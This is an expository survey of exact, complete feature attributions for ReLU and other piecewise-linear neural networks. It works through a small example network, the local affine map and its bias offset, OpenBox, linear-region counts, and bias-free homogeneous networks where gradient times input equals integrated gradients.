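# Completeness and exact decompositions of the output of piecewise-linear neural networks

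## Attribution, completeness and the local affine map

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into one or more numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Feature attribution is an attempt to explain one of these scores, for a single input, by giving each input value a number that measures how much it contributed. The resulting list of numbers, called an attribution, is complete when its entries add up to the score, or to the difference between that score and the score at some reference input.

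Networks whose only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units, along with several related designs, are piecewise linear. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region they compute a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Around almost any input, the score therefore splits exactly into one term per input and a constant. The constant doesn't belong to any single input, and methods that aim at completeness differ mainly in how they treat it.

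### Units, biases and a small example

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, then adds the products and its own constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. It applies an activation function to the pre-activation and passes the result to the next layer. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When its pre-activation is positive, the unit is on and passes the number along unchanged; otherwise it is off and passes zero.

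The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, it produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit as the quantity to explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. Because the softmax is curved, the exact split into an input part and a constant holds for the logit but not for the probability.

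A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) + 2

Unit A has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. Unit B has weights 1 and −1 and bias 1. The output unit has weight 2 on A, weight −1 on B, and bias 2. At the input (2, 1) both pre-activations equal 2, so both units are on, and the output is 2·2 − 2 + 2 = 4.

### Two totals for a complete attribution

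Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put the problem this way: pick one output unit, and determine the contribution of each input feature to it. Completeness adds a condition on the total, and the literature contains two versions of that condition. In one, the attributions a1, …, an sum to the output:

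a1 + … + an = f(x)

In the other, they sum to a difference:

a1 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x′ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by noting that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For image networks they suggest a black image. Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline version of completeness is also called "summation to delta" in the work on DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline, and "efficiency" in cooperative game theory.

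The two conditions agree only if the network outputs zero at the baseline. At the natural baseline (0, 0), unit A of the example network is off and unit B has pre-activation 1, so the output is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. Completeness with respect to the output therefore requires the attributions at (2, 1) to sum to 4, while completeness relative to the baseline requires them to sum to 3. The difference is the baseline output of 1, which a method has to either spread over the inputs or list separately.

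Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, because the attributions then divide the output itself among the inputs. They report that such a baseline exists for most deep networks, but it may not represent the absence of the input features. In the example network, the baseline (1, 0) has output exactly zero, but it gives x1 credit only for rising from 1 to 2, and x1 = 1 does not mean that x1 is absent. The totals f(x) and f(x) − f(x′) are also easy to confuse. Sarpong and Commey give the total for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the layers, as f(x), then group it with methods whose total is f(x) − f(x′). That grouping is correct only when f(x′) = 0.

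"Completeness" has another meaning, which can cause confusion. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) distinguishes parts that sum to the output from an object that determines the network's whole behaviour near the input. An attribution can sum to the output but give very little information about that behaviour. For example, the lists (4, 0), (0, 4) and (100, −96) all sum to 4.

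Because the total constrains the attributions so little, Sundararajan and colleagues impose further requirements, two of which recur throughout the literature. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions, however different their weights and layers. This second requirement is useful in practice because training can produce different sets of weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of the function should not depend on which set training produced.

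### Deriving the local affine map

An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant, w·x + c. Only the ReLUs prevent the whole network from being written in this form. At a given input, though, each ReLU either copies its pre-activation or replaces it with zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or 0. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) replaces the ReLUs with these multiplications for a network of any depth. Two hidden layers are enough to show the pattern.

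Let W1, W2 and W3 be the weight matrices of the two hidden layers and the output layer, and let b1, b2 and b3 hold their biases. Run the network once on x and record which units are on. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and let D2 do the same for the second hidden layer. The outputs h1 and h2 of the hidden layers are then

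h1 = D1(W1x + b1)

h2 = D2(W2h1 + b2)

and the network's output is f(x) = W3h2 + b3. Inserting the expression for h1 into h2, and h2 into f, gives

f(x) = W3D2W2D1W1x + W3D2W2D1b1 + W3D2b2 + b3

The terms that multiply x form the weight vector, w = W3D2W2D1W1, and the remaining terms add up to the constant, c = W3D2W2D1b1 + W3D2b2 + b3. Each bias passes through the on–off matrices and weights that follow it, so a bias whose unit is off adds nothing to c. Each additional layer multiplies the previous result by one more D and one more W, then adds its own bias.

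In the example network there is one hidden layer, and at (2, 1) its matrix D is the identity because both units are on. The weight on x1 is 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1, and the weight on x2 is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. The constant is 2·(−1) + (−1)·1 + 2 = −1. So

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 − 1

and at (2, 1) this gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, as it should.

The formula holds beyond the point (2, 1). The matrices D depend only on which units are on, called the activation pattern, and a small enough change to the input doesn't change this pattern unless some pre-activation is exactly zero. The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region, where the network equals a single affine function w·x + c, its local affine map. Hein and colleagues describe the region as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, since every pre-activation is an affine function of x within the region and must keep its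 sign. Linear regions are therefore convex, with flat sides. The example network has four of them, which meet along the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = −1.

| Unit A | Unit B | Inputs in the region | Output there | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > −1 | x1 + 3·x2 − 1 | −1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 < −1 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 | 0 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 − x2 > −1 | −x1 + x2 + 1 | 1 |
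| off | off | x1 + x2 < 1 and x1 − x2 < −1 | 2 | 2 |

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six common definitions of a linear region that are not equivalent. Some depend on the activation pattern, as the one used here does, and others on the function alone. One of the paper's examples, a network with six hidden units, has seven regions by activation pattern and three under the coarsest definitions. The choice of definition matters little for attribution, because two neighbouring activation patterns that produce the same affine function also produce the same w and c, although the biases that make up c may come from different units.

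*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) cites a converse result by Arora and colleagues that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function.

### Other layers

The derivation also applies unchanged to many components of practical networks besides weighted sums and ReLUs. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) goes through these layer by layer and separates operations that are already affine from those that a fixed matrix can replace once the input is known.

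A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix with many repeated entries and many zeros. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values by their mean, is also multiplication by a fixed matrix. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so the network is no longer a simple chain. To find the weight on an input in the local affine map of such a network, Armenta multiplies the weights along each path from that input to the output and adds the products, counting any path through a unit that is off as zero. A skip connection only adds more paths to this sum. In the example network, x2 reaches the output through A with product 1·2 = 2 and through B with product (−1)·(−1) = 1, so its weight is 3, as before.

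Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. At a given input, it is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones that selects those values. Armenta also points out that max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so ReLU units could replace a max-pooling layer. With max pooling, the record that determines w and c has to include the positions of the maxima as well as the on–off states. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) calls this record the state of the nonlinearities, which is the sign of the pre-activation for a ReLU and the position of the maximum for max pooling.

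Batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals to make training easier, is affine only at test time. During training it subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples and divides by the batch's standard deviation, both of which change with the inputs. At test time it uses a stored mean m and standard deviation s, and turns a signal z into g·(z − m)/s + t, where g and t are constants from training. This map has slope g/s and constant t − g·m/s, and the constant goes into c together with the ordinary biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call such constants implicit biases and report that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones. A network whose convolutions have no bias parameters can therefore still have a substantial c.

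Some variants of the ReLU change only the entries of D. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope, which replaces the 0 on the diagonal. Other piecewise-linear activation functions have pieces with nonzero intercepts. The hard tanh, for instance, outputs 1 for every pre-activation above 1, so its slope there is 0 but the constant 1 has to be included in c. Smooth functions such as the ordinary tanh have no linear pieces, so a network that uses them has no linear regions and the derivation does not apply.

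### On the boundaries

On the border between two regions, at least one pre-activation is exactly zero, or two entries tie in a max-pooling patch. The formulas of the adjoining regions still give the same output there, because a unit with pre-activation zero outputs zero whether one treats it as on or off. In the example network, all four regions meet at the input (0, 1), and all four formulas in the table give 2 there.

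However, the split into an input part and a constant is no longer unique. At (0, 1) the four formulas give an input part w·x and a constant of 3 and −1, 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Software has to use one of them, and the usual convention is to set the ReLU's slope at zero to zero. Here that treats both units as off and puts the whole output of 2 into the constant. Armenta uses the same convention and shows that the parts still add up to the output.

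The convention breaks implementation invariance at some inputs. For example, the network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 computes the same function as f(x) = x. At x = 1, the plain version has an input part of 1 and a constant of 0. In the ReLU version, both units have a pre-activation of zero, so the convention gives them slope zero, and the input part is 0 while the constant is 1. Armenta concludes that a split of this kind is invariant at almost every input but not at every input. The exceptions all lie on finitely many hyperplanes, flat sets one dimension smaller than the input space, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. Such an input can still be chosen deliberately, since all zeros is a common baseline and sets every pre-activation to zero in a ReLU network without biases.

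### Gradient times input and the total offset

Inside a region, w is the gradient of the network, so each entry is the rate at which the output changes with one input. The simplest attribution with a claim to exactness is gradient times input, which multiplies each input's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Ancona and colleagues trace it to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, who proposed it to make attribution maps sharper. Sundararajan and colleagues give a better reason for it. People who work with linear models routinely look at each coefficient times its feature's value, and the gradient is the nearest thing a deep network has to a coefficient.

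At (2, 1) the gradient of the example network is (1, 3), so gradient times input is (2·1, 1·3) = (2, 3). These sum to 5, and the output is 4. The missing −1 is the constant c of the local affine map, the total offset:

c = f(x) − w·x

This discrepancy is exactly the constant term of the local affine map. One forward pass gives f(x), one backward pass gives the gradient, and subtracting the dot product of the gradient and x from f(x) gives the discrepancy. Away from the boundaries between linear regions, it depends only on the function that the network computes, because both f(x) and the gradient do.

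Srinivas and Fleuret explain the gap by counting parameters. A linear model with D input features has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 parameters, so a list with one number per feature has no place for the bias. This omission seems harmless for a single linear model, because the bias is the same for every input and can be stated once. In a deep network the constant changes from region to region, as the last column of the table shows, so no single value stated in advance can make up for the omission.

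The total offset can be zero even when individual biases contribute to the output. At (0, 2) the example network outputs 4, with unit A on and unit B off. Gradient times input is (0, 4) there, which is complete with respect to the output. The bias of A contributes 2·(−1) = −2 and the output bias contributes 2, so the two cancel. The offset can also equal the whole output. At (−2, 0) both units are off, the gradient is zero, and the attribution is (0, 0) although the output is 2. This also violates sensitivity, because the input differs from the baseline (0, 0) only in x1 and the output changes from 1 to 2, yet x1 receives zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to gradients using a network with one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero and its total offset is 1.

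The relative importance of the offset c depends on the size of the input. Hein and colleagues prove that an input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, c stays fixed while the input part grows in proportion to the scale, unless that part is zero. Multiplying (2, 1) by ten raises the example network's output to 49, with gradient times input contributing 50 and the offset still contributing −1. Pixel values have an upper limit, however, so image classifiers cannot rely on this scaling to make the offset negligible. Srinivas and Fleuret observed large implicit biases, and even if some of them cancel, there is no general reason to expect c to be small at the inputs people want to explain.

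An attribution method for piecewise-linear networks therefore needs a way to handle the constant −1. It can report the constant alongside the weights. A designer can also remove the biases from the network so that no constant arises. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline x′ to x and so accounts for f(x) − f(x′), which is 3 at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Other methods split the −1 into contributions from the biases of individual units, and some then pass those contributions back to x1 and x2.

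## OpenBox: rewriting a network as a set of linear classifiers

The most direct way to handle the constant is to report the whole local affine map, with its weights, its constant and the region where it applies. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called OpenBox. OpenBox treats the network as a collection of linear classifiers, one per linear region, and explains a prediction by the weights of the classifier that produced it.

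### Computing the classifier and its region

OpenBox runs the network once on an input, records the activation pattern and computes the local affine map as derived above. For a network with several classes, the map has one row of weights and one constant per class, and applying the softmax to its scores reproduces the network's probabilities exactly. Chu and colleagues call each row of weights the decision features of that class.

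OpenBox also writes out the half-spaces that bound the region, as one inequality for each hidden unit. It discards the inequalities that the others already imply. The coefficients of the rest show which changes to the input would move it out of the region.

For the example network at (2, 1), the classifier is the score x1 + 3·x2 − 1, and the inequalities x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > −1 define its region. Neither inequality implies the other, so the region has two boundary lines.

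The distance from an input to a unit's wall is the absolute value of the pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient. At (2, 1) both pre-activations equal 2. Their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both have length √2, so both walls are 2/√2 = √2 ≈ 1.41 away, and the nearest points on them are (1, 0) and (1, 2). In a deeper network a wall can bend where it meets another wall, so the formula may give the wrong distance to walls farther away. The distance to the nearest wall is still right, because no unit switches between the input and that wall.

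The classifier does not match the network outside its region. At (0, 0) it gives −1 while the network outputs 1, and at (0, 3) it gives 8 while the network outputs 6.

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns, so instead of listing them all, OpenBox goes through the training inputs and stores a classifier and its region whenever it finds a new pattern. Later inputs can add more classifiers. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs and to the number of features.

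### What "exact" and "consistent" mean

Chu and colleagues call an interpretation exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent if similar inputs receive similar interpretations. OpenBox is exact by algebra, but its consistency is guaranteed only within a region, where all inputs receive identical decision features. Across a boundary between regions, the features can differ however close the inputs are. Srinivas and Fleuret call this constancy within a region weak dependence. Gradient times input lacks it because its entries change with the input even within a region.

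The decision features alone are not a complete attribution, because OpenBox displays the weights without multiplying them by the input values and leaves the classifier's constant out of the display. At (2, 1), the decision features are (1, 3), and their sum equals the output of 4 only by coincidence. At (3, 1), in the same region, they are still (1, 3), but the output is 5.

### What the experiments found

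The experiments used small ReLU networks. One had 22 hidden units and classified 20,000 points in the plane. Two others had ten hidden units each and separated pairs of clothing types in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images. Only a small share of the possible activation patterns appeared: 266 of about 4.2 million for the points, 78 of 1,024 for ankle boots and bags, and 23 of 1,024 for coats and pullovers.

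Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. On 600 test images from each clothing pair, OpenBox matched the network's probabilities exactly, while LIME's fitted models had errors, which were large for coats and pullovers. They also compared each image's decision features with those of its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, was 1 for about half the images. LIME's similarity was lower throughout.

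OpenBox was almost certain not to lose the comparison of probabilities, because it recomputes the network's own output. In another test, with a less predictable result, Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the probabilities more on average than zeroing those chosen by LIME, and it changed more of the predicted labels.

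Exact weights can still be hard to interpret. For coats and pullovers, the network reached 86.8% test accuracy, against 83.9% for logistic regression, but its decision features looked cluttered. Training with non-negative and sparse weights gave 86.7% accuracy and produced features that clearly highlighted collars and shoulders. In this constrained network, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so one linear classifier described how the network classified almost all of them. Such a description is very useful, but it requires regions that contain many inputs.

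### How many regions, and how far to the nearest wall

Larger networks have much smaller regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A line through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had hidden units, and this ratio changed little over 20 passes through the training data. A plane through three training images contained about 40,000 regions for a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. These counts are far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with the number of units.

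Inputs can be close to a boundary between linear regions even when a line through the input space crosses few boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For 192 units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

More recently, Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, enumerated every region of small trained networks over the entire input space. With five inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units, they found about 6,900 regions, and with four such layers, about 5 million. For a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, trained on California house prices, they stopped the search at 8 million regions, before it was complete.

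Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. The average region of the house-price network therefore has at most 16 walls, so most of the 128 inequalities that OpenBox would produce for it are redundant. Regions that contain training data tend to have more walls than this.

These distances also change during training. Hanin and Rolnick saw the regions expand early in training and then contract, and *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the distance from data points to their nearest region boundaries likewise rises and then falls. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a later finding that, late in training, regions move away from the data points and towards the decision boundary.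 The 2019 distances may therefore understate how far data points lie from region boundaries in networks trained for much longer.

The training objective also affects the number and size of the linear regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four objectives on a two-dimensional dataset. The ordinary supervised classifier produced the most regions, and self-distillation, which trains without labels, produced the largest regions on average.

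### Training for larger regions

If small regions limit an exact explanation, one remedy is to train the network to have larger ones. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) starts from the distance formula, which implies that a wall is far away when the pre-activation is large and its gradient is small. Maximising the distance to the nearest wall directly is difficult because only one unit at a time determines it. The paper instead penalises every hidden unit by the squared length of its gradient, plus an extra amount if its pre-activation lies between −1 and 1.

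They tested the penalty on MNIST with a four-layer fully connected network and measured the distance to a linear region's boundary in two ways. One is straight-line distance. The other is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Because linear regions are convex, this second distance equals the smallest change to a single pixel that reaches the boundary.

| Training | Test accuracy | Regions among 10,000 test images | Median distance to nearest wall | Median single-pixel change that reaches a wall |
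|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.0530 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.1593 |

After ordinary training, no two test images shared a region, so OpenBox would need a separate classifier for each image, and its consistency guarantee wouldn't apply to any two of them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the median single-pixel change of 0.0053 is slightly more than one of the 255 grey steps in a standard image file.

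The penalty increased the median distance about fifteenfold at the same accuracy, and about fiftyfold with accuracy one percentage point lower. Most test images were still alone in their regions. With the stronger penalty, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1 and 7.

The gains were smaller for other networks. For a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recorded vowels, the median distance rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same accuracy, although Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data. For an 18-layer residual network on photographs from Caltech-256, with about 270,000 input values, computing the distances took too much computation, so they instead measured how much the gradient changed within a small neighbourhood of each image. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%, which is little evidence that the MNIST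 result holds for large image classifiers.

Larger regions are useful for measuring robustness as well as for explanation. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes a penalty that pushes both the region's walls and the decision boundary away from each training point. If the decision boundary is closer to a point than any wall is, the local classifier gives the exact size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This gave an exact answer for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

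### The objection that exactness is only local

These measurements support a serious objection to OpenBox and to every other account based on the local affine map. Such an account is exact only in a region that may contain no other input of interest, so the weights at one image of a 7 may not apply to a slightly different 7.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this objection. They consider someone who knows only a class of functions that contains the network and the network's output at one point. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that remain possible. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

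If the class contains only affine functions, the gradient is highly informative, because the gradient and the output together determine the function. The gradient is not informative at all if the class contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained point so that its gradient there has the required value. This doesn't affect the fit at the sample points, so knowing the gradient doesn't narrow down the function's values elsewhere. Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for piecewise-linear functions.

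Completeness alone doesn't avoid the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, using complete and linear attributions to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing, even near the input. Linear means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The theorem doesn't cover OpenBox's decision features because they don't add up to the output.

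Despite this objection, the local weights are still the network's true derivatives at that input. They give the exact effect of any sufficiently small change, which neither a fitted approximation such as LIME nor an arbitrary list with the right total can guarantee. Günther and colleagues show that gradient explanations become informative when they are guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. OpenBox's inequalities provide this guarantee by specifying how small the change must be. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of the region, and it is of very little use for the ordinary MNIST network.

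Region size alone doesn't determine how quickly the explanation becomes misleading, because the weights on the two sides of a boundary may be nearly the same. When a single unit switches off, the gradient loses one term, the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's output multiplied by the gradient of its pre-activation. In the example network, switching off A removes 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2) and changes the weights from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), which reverses the sign of the weight on x1. In a network with thousands of units, one term may be a small part of the total. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had similar affine functions, so a count of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network is in practice.

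That similarity has to be checked empirically for each network. Lee and colleagues made this kind of check on Caltech-256 by comparing gradients across walls rather than measuring distances to them. Larger changes, such as replacing an entire object in a photograph with black pixels, can cross many walls, and the exactness of the local map doesn't guarantee anything about the effect of such changes.

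## Networks without biases: gradient times input becomes complete

Every term in the total offset contains a bias, so a network without biases has no offset, and its gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. However, if this network replaces one with biases, the attribution explains the replacement, which computes a different function from the original.

### Homogeneity and Euler's theorem

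A network is nonnegatively homogeneous if multiplying its input by any number α of zero or more multiplies its output by the same number:

f(αx) = α·f(x)

The ReLU has this property because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) whenever α is not negative. A weighted sum without a bias has it too. Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by α therefore multiplies the pre-activations and outputs of every layer by α, including the output of the network. The property fails for f(x) = ax + b when b ≠ 0, because setting α to 0 would require f(0) = 0, but f(0) = b.

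Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that other common layers are also nonnegatively homogeneous. These include any activation function with two linear pieces that meet at the origin, such as the leaky ReLU. Average pooling qualifies because it is linear, and max pooling qualifies because multiplying every entry of a patch by the same α doesn't change which entry is largest. Hesse and colleagues call a nonnegatively homogeneous network an X-DNN.

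Completeness follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Differentiating both sides of f(αx) = α·f(x) with respect to α gives ∇f(αx)·x on the left and f(x) on the right. At α = 1 this becomes

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

which is the sum of gradient times input. Srinivas and Fleuret obtain the same equation from a first-order Taylor expansion of f((1 + ε)x). For a ReLU network one can also read it off the formula for the local affine map, but Euler's theorem covers functions that are not piecewise linear.

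The converse also holds. Suppose a continuous piecewise-linear network has zero total offset in every region. Along any ray from the origin, the output in each region is the distance from the origin times a slope. The slope can't change at a boundary between regions, because the output would jump. The network is therefore nonnegatively homogeneous, so among continuous piecewise-linear networks, gradient times input is complete everywhere only for the nonnegatively homogeneous ones.

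Deleting the biases from the example network leaves 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1) the pre-activations are 3 and 1, so the output is 2·3 − 1 = 5. Both units are still active, so the gradient is still (1, 3) and the attribution is still (2, 3). The attribution is now complete only because deleting the biases changed the output from 4 to 5, and it explains the original network no better than before.

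At other inputs the attribution changes too. At (0.5, 0.25), the original network has unit A off and unit B on. Its output is 0.75, and gradient times input is (−0.5, 0.25) with an offset of 1. Without biases, both units are on, the output is 1.25, and the attribution is (0.5, 0.75), which reverses the sign for x1.

### Degree k and integrated gradients

A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(αx) = α^k·f(x) for positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = k·f(x), so gradient times input adds up to k times the output, and dividing it by k makes it complete. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 has degree 2. At (2, 1) its output is 2 and its gradient is (1, 2), so gradient times input is (2, 2). Half of that is (1, 1), which adds up to the output. Such products occur in the gated layers of transformers.

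The division by k also appears in integrated gradients, which multiplies its path-averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline. The path is a straight line, so from the all-zeros baseline its points are αx with α between 0 and 1. Differentiating the definition of degree k with respect to one input xi shows that the gradient at αx is α^(k−1) times the gradient at x. The average of α^(k−1) over that range is 1/k, so the attribution to xi is

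(1/k)·xi·∂f/∂xi

Hesse and colleagues prove this for every k of at least 1. The gradient may not exist at the origin, but a single point doesn't affect the average along the path. For an X-DNN, where k = 1, integrated gradients from zero is exactly gradient times input, so computing it takes one gradient evaluation instead of the 20 to 300 that the usual numerical approximation needs.

Gradient times input is complete in a bias-free network because scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change which units are on. The linear regions are therefore cones with their tips at the origin, and the line from zero to an input stays in one region, where the gradient is constant. In the original example network, which has biases, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) crosses the boundary x1 + x2 = 1 a third of the way along, and the gradient changes there.

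Gradient times input on an X-DNN therefore has the properties of integrated gradients, including sensitivity relative to the zero baseline, which it lacks on ordinary networks. The two versions of completeness also coincide because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, a network outputs zero for a zero input if all its biases are zero and its activation functions pass through the origin.

### The accuracy cost of removing the biases

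A homogeneous network can't represent every function that an ordinary one can. For example, with a single input x, it can't learn whether x exceeds 1, because its output has the same sign for all positive x. A homogeneous classifier also predicts the same class when all its input values shrink by the same factor. Hesse and colleagues tested this by multiplying normalised photographs by smaller and smaller factors, which lowers their contrast. Accuracy fell sharply for an ordinary AlexNet, an early image classifier, but stayed the same for the version without biases. Ignoring scale in this way is an advantage if contrast is irrelevant to the task, but it's a defect if the input's overall magnitude carries information.

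To measure how much accuracy is lost by removing biases, they trained three image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct category is among the five that the network scores highest. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

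| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap with biases | Gap without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap nearly vanishes without biases, as the theorem implies, and the remainder comes from the numerical approximation. With biases the gap is large, so the two methods give very different attributions on ordinary networks.

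Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy surprisingly minor. That seems fair for AlexNet and VGG16, but their ResNet-50 variant makes about 19% more top-5 errors without biases. The variant was designed to train without normalisation, so it satisfies the theorem once its bias parameters are removed. The standard ResNet-50 also has implicit biases from batch normalisation.

Evidence on networks with normalisation layers is less favourable. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares B-cos networks with conventional ImageNet classifiers and with versions of those classifiers trained without biases in the convolution and normalisation layers. Its figures imply that removing the biases lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.8 to 7.3 percentage points across eleven architectures. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% for the standard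 ResNet-50 and from 77.4% to 70.1% for ResNet-101. The accuracies with biases are published figures for existing networks, so differences in training may account for part of the loss. Still, the losses are not as small for every architecture as they are in the table above.

### Attribution quality and training with attributions

Hesse and colleagues also compared attribution methods on the AlexNet without biases. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced a growing share of them with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image, and recorded either the logit of the correct class or the accuracy. Each score in the table is the area under the resulting curve.

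| Attribution | Gradient evaluations | Logit, keeping the most positive pixels (higher is better) | Logit, keeping the most negative pixels (lower is better) | Accuracy, keeping the largest attributions (higher is better) | Accuracy, removing the largest attributions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
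| Expected gradients, one sample | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Gradient alone | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random | – | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines, and with one sample it gives only a rough estimate. Gradient times input again matches integrated gradients, as the theorem requires. It beats the other methods that need little computation on every measure except the last, where the gradient alone does best. Because the comparison omits gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, where the method is not complete, it can't separate the benefit of completeness from the benefit of multiplying the gradient by the input.

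Speed matters most when the attributions are part of training. An attribution prior is an extra penalty that steers a network towards attributions of a desired kind, so the attributions must be recomputed at every training step. Hesse and colleagues used a prior that favours attributions concentrated on few features. Their task was to predict who would be alive ten years later, using 118 medical attributes for 13,000 people from NHANES I, an American health survey. To simulate scarce data, they drew 200 random subsets of 100 data points each.

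Gradient times input on the network without biases gave better predictions on average than the other methods that need one gradient. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match it and did slightly better with more, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to their own method's fixed baseline and lack of biases. Without any prior, removing the biases hardly affected the predictions. In a separate timing test on a ResNet-50, a training step with 32-sample expected gradients took about 130 times as long.

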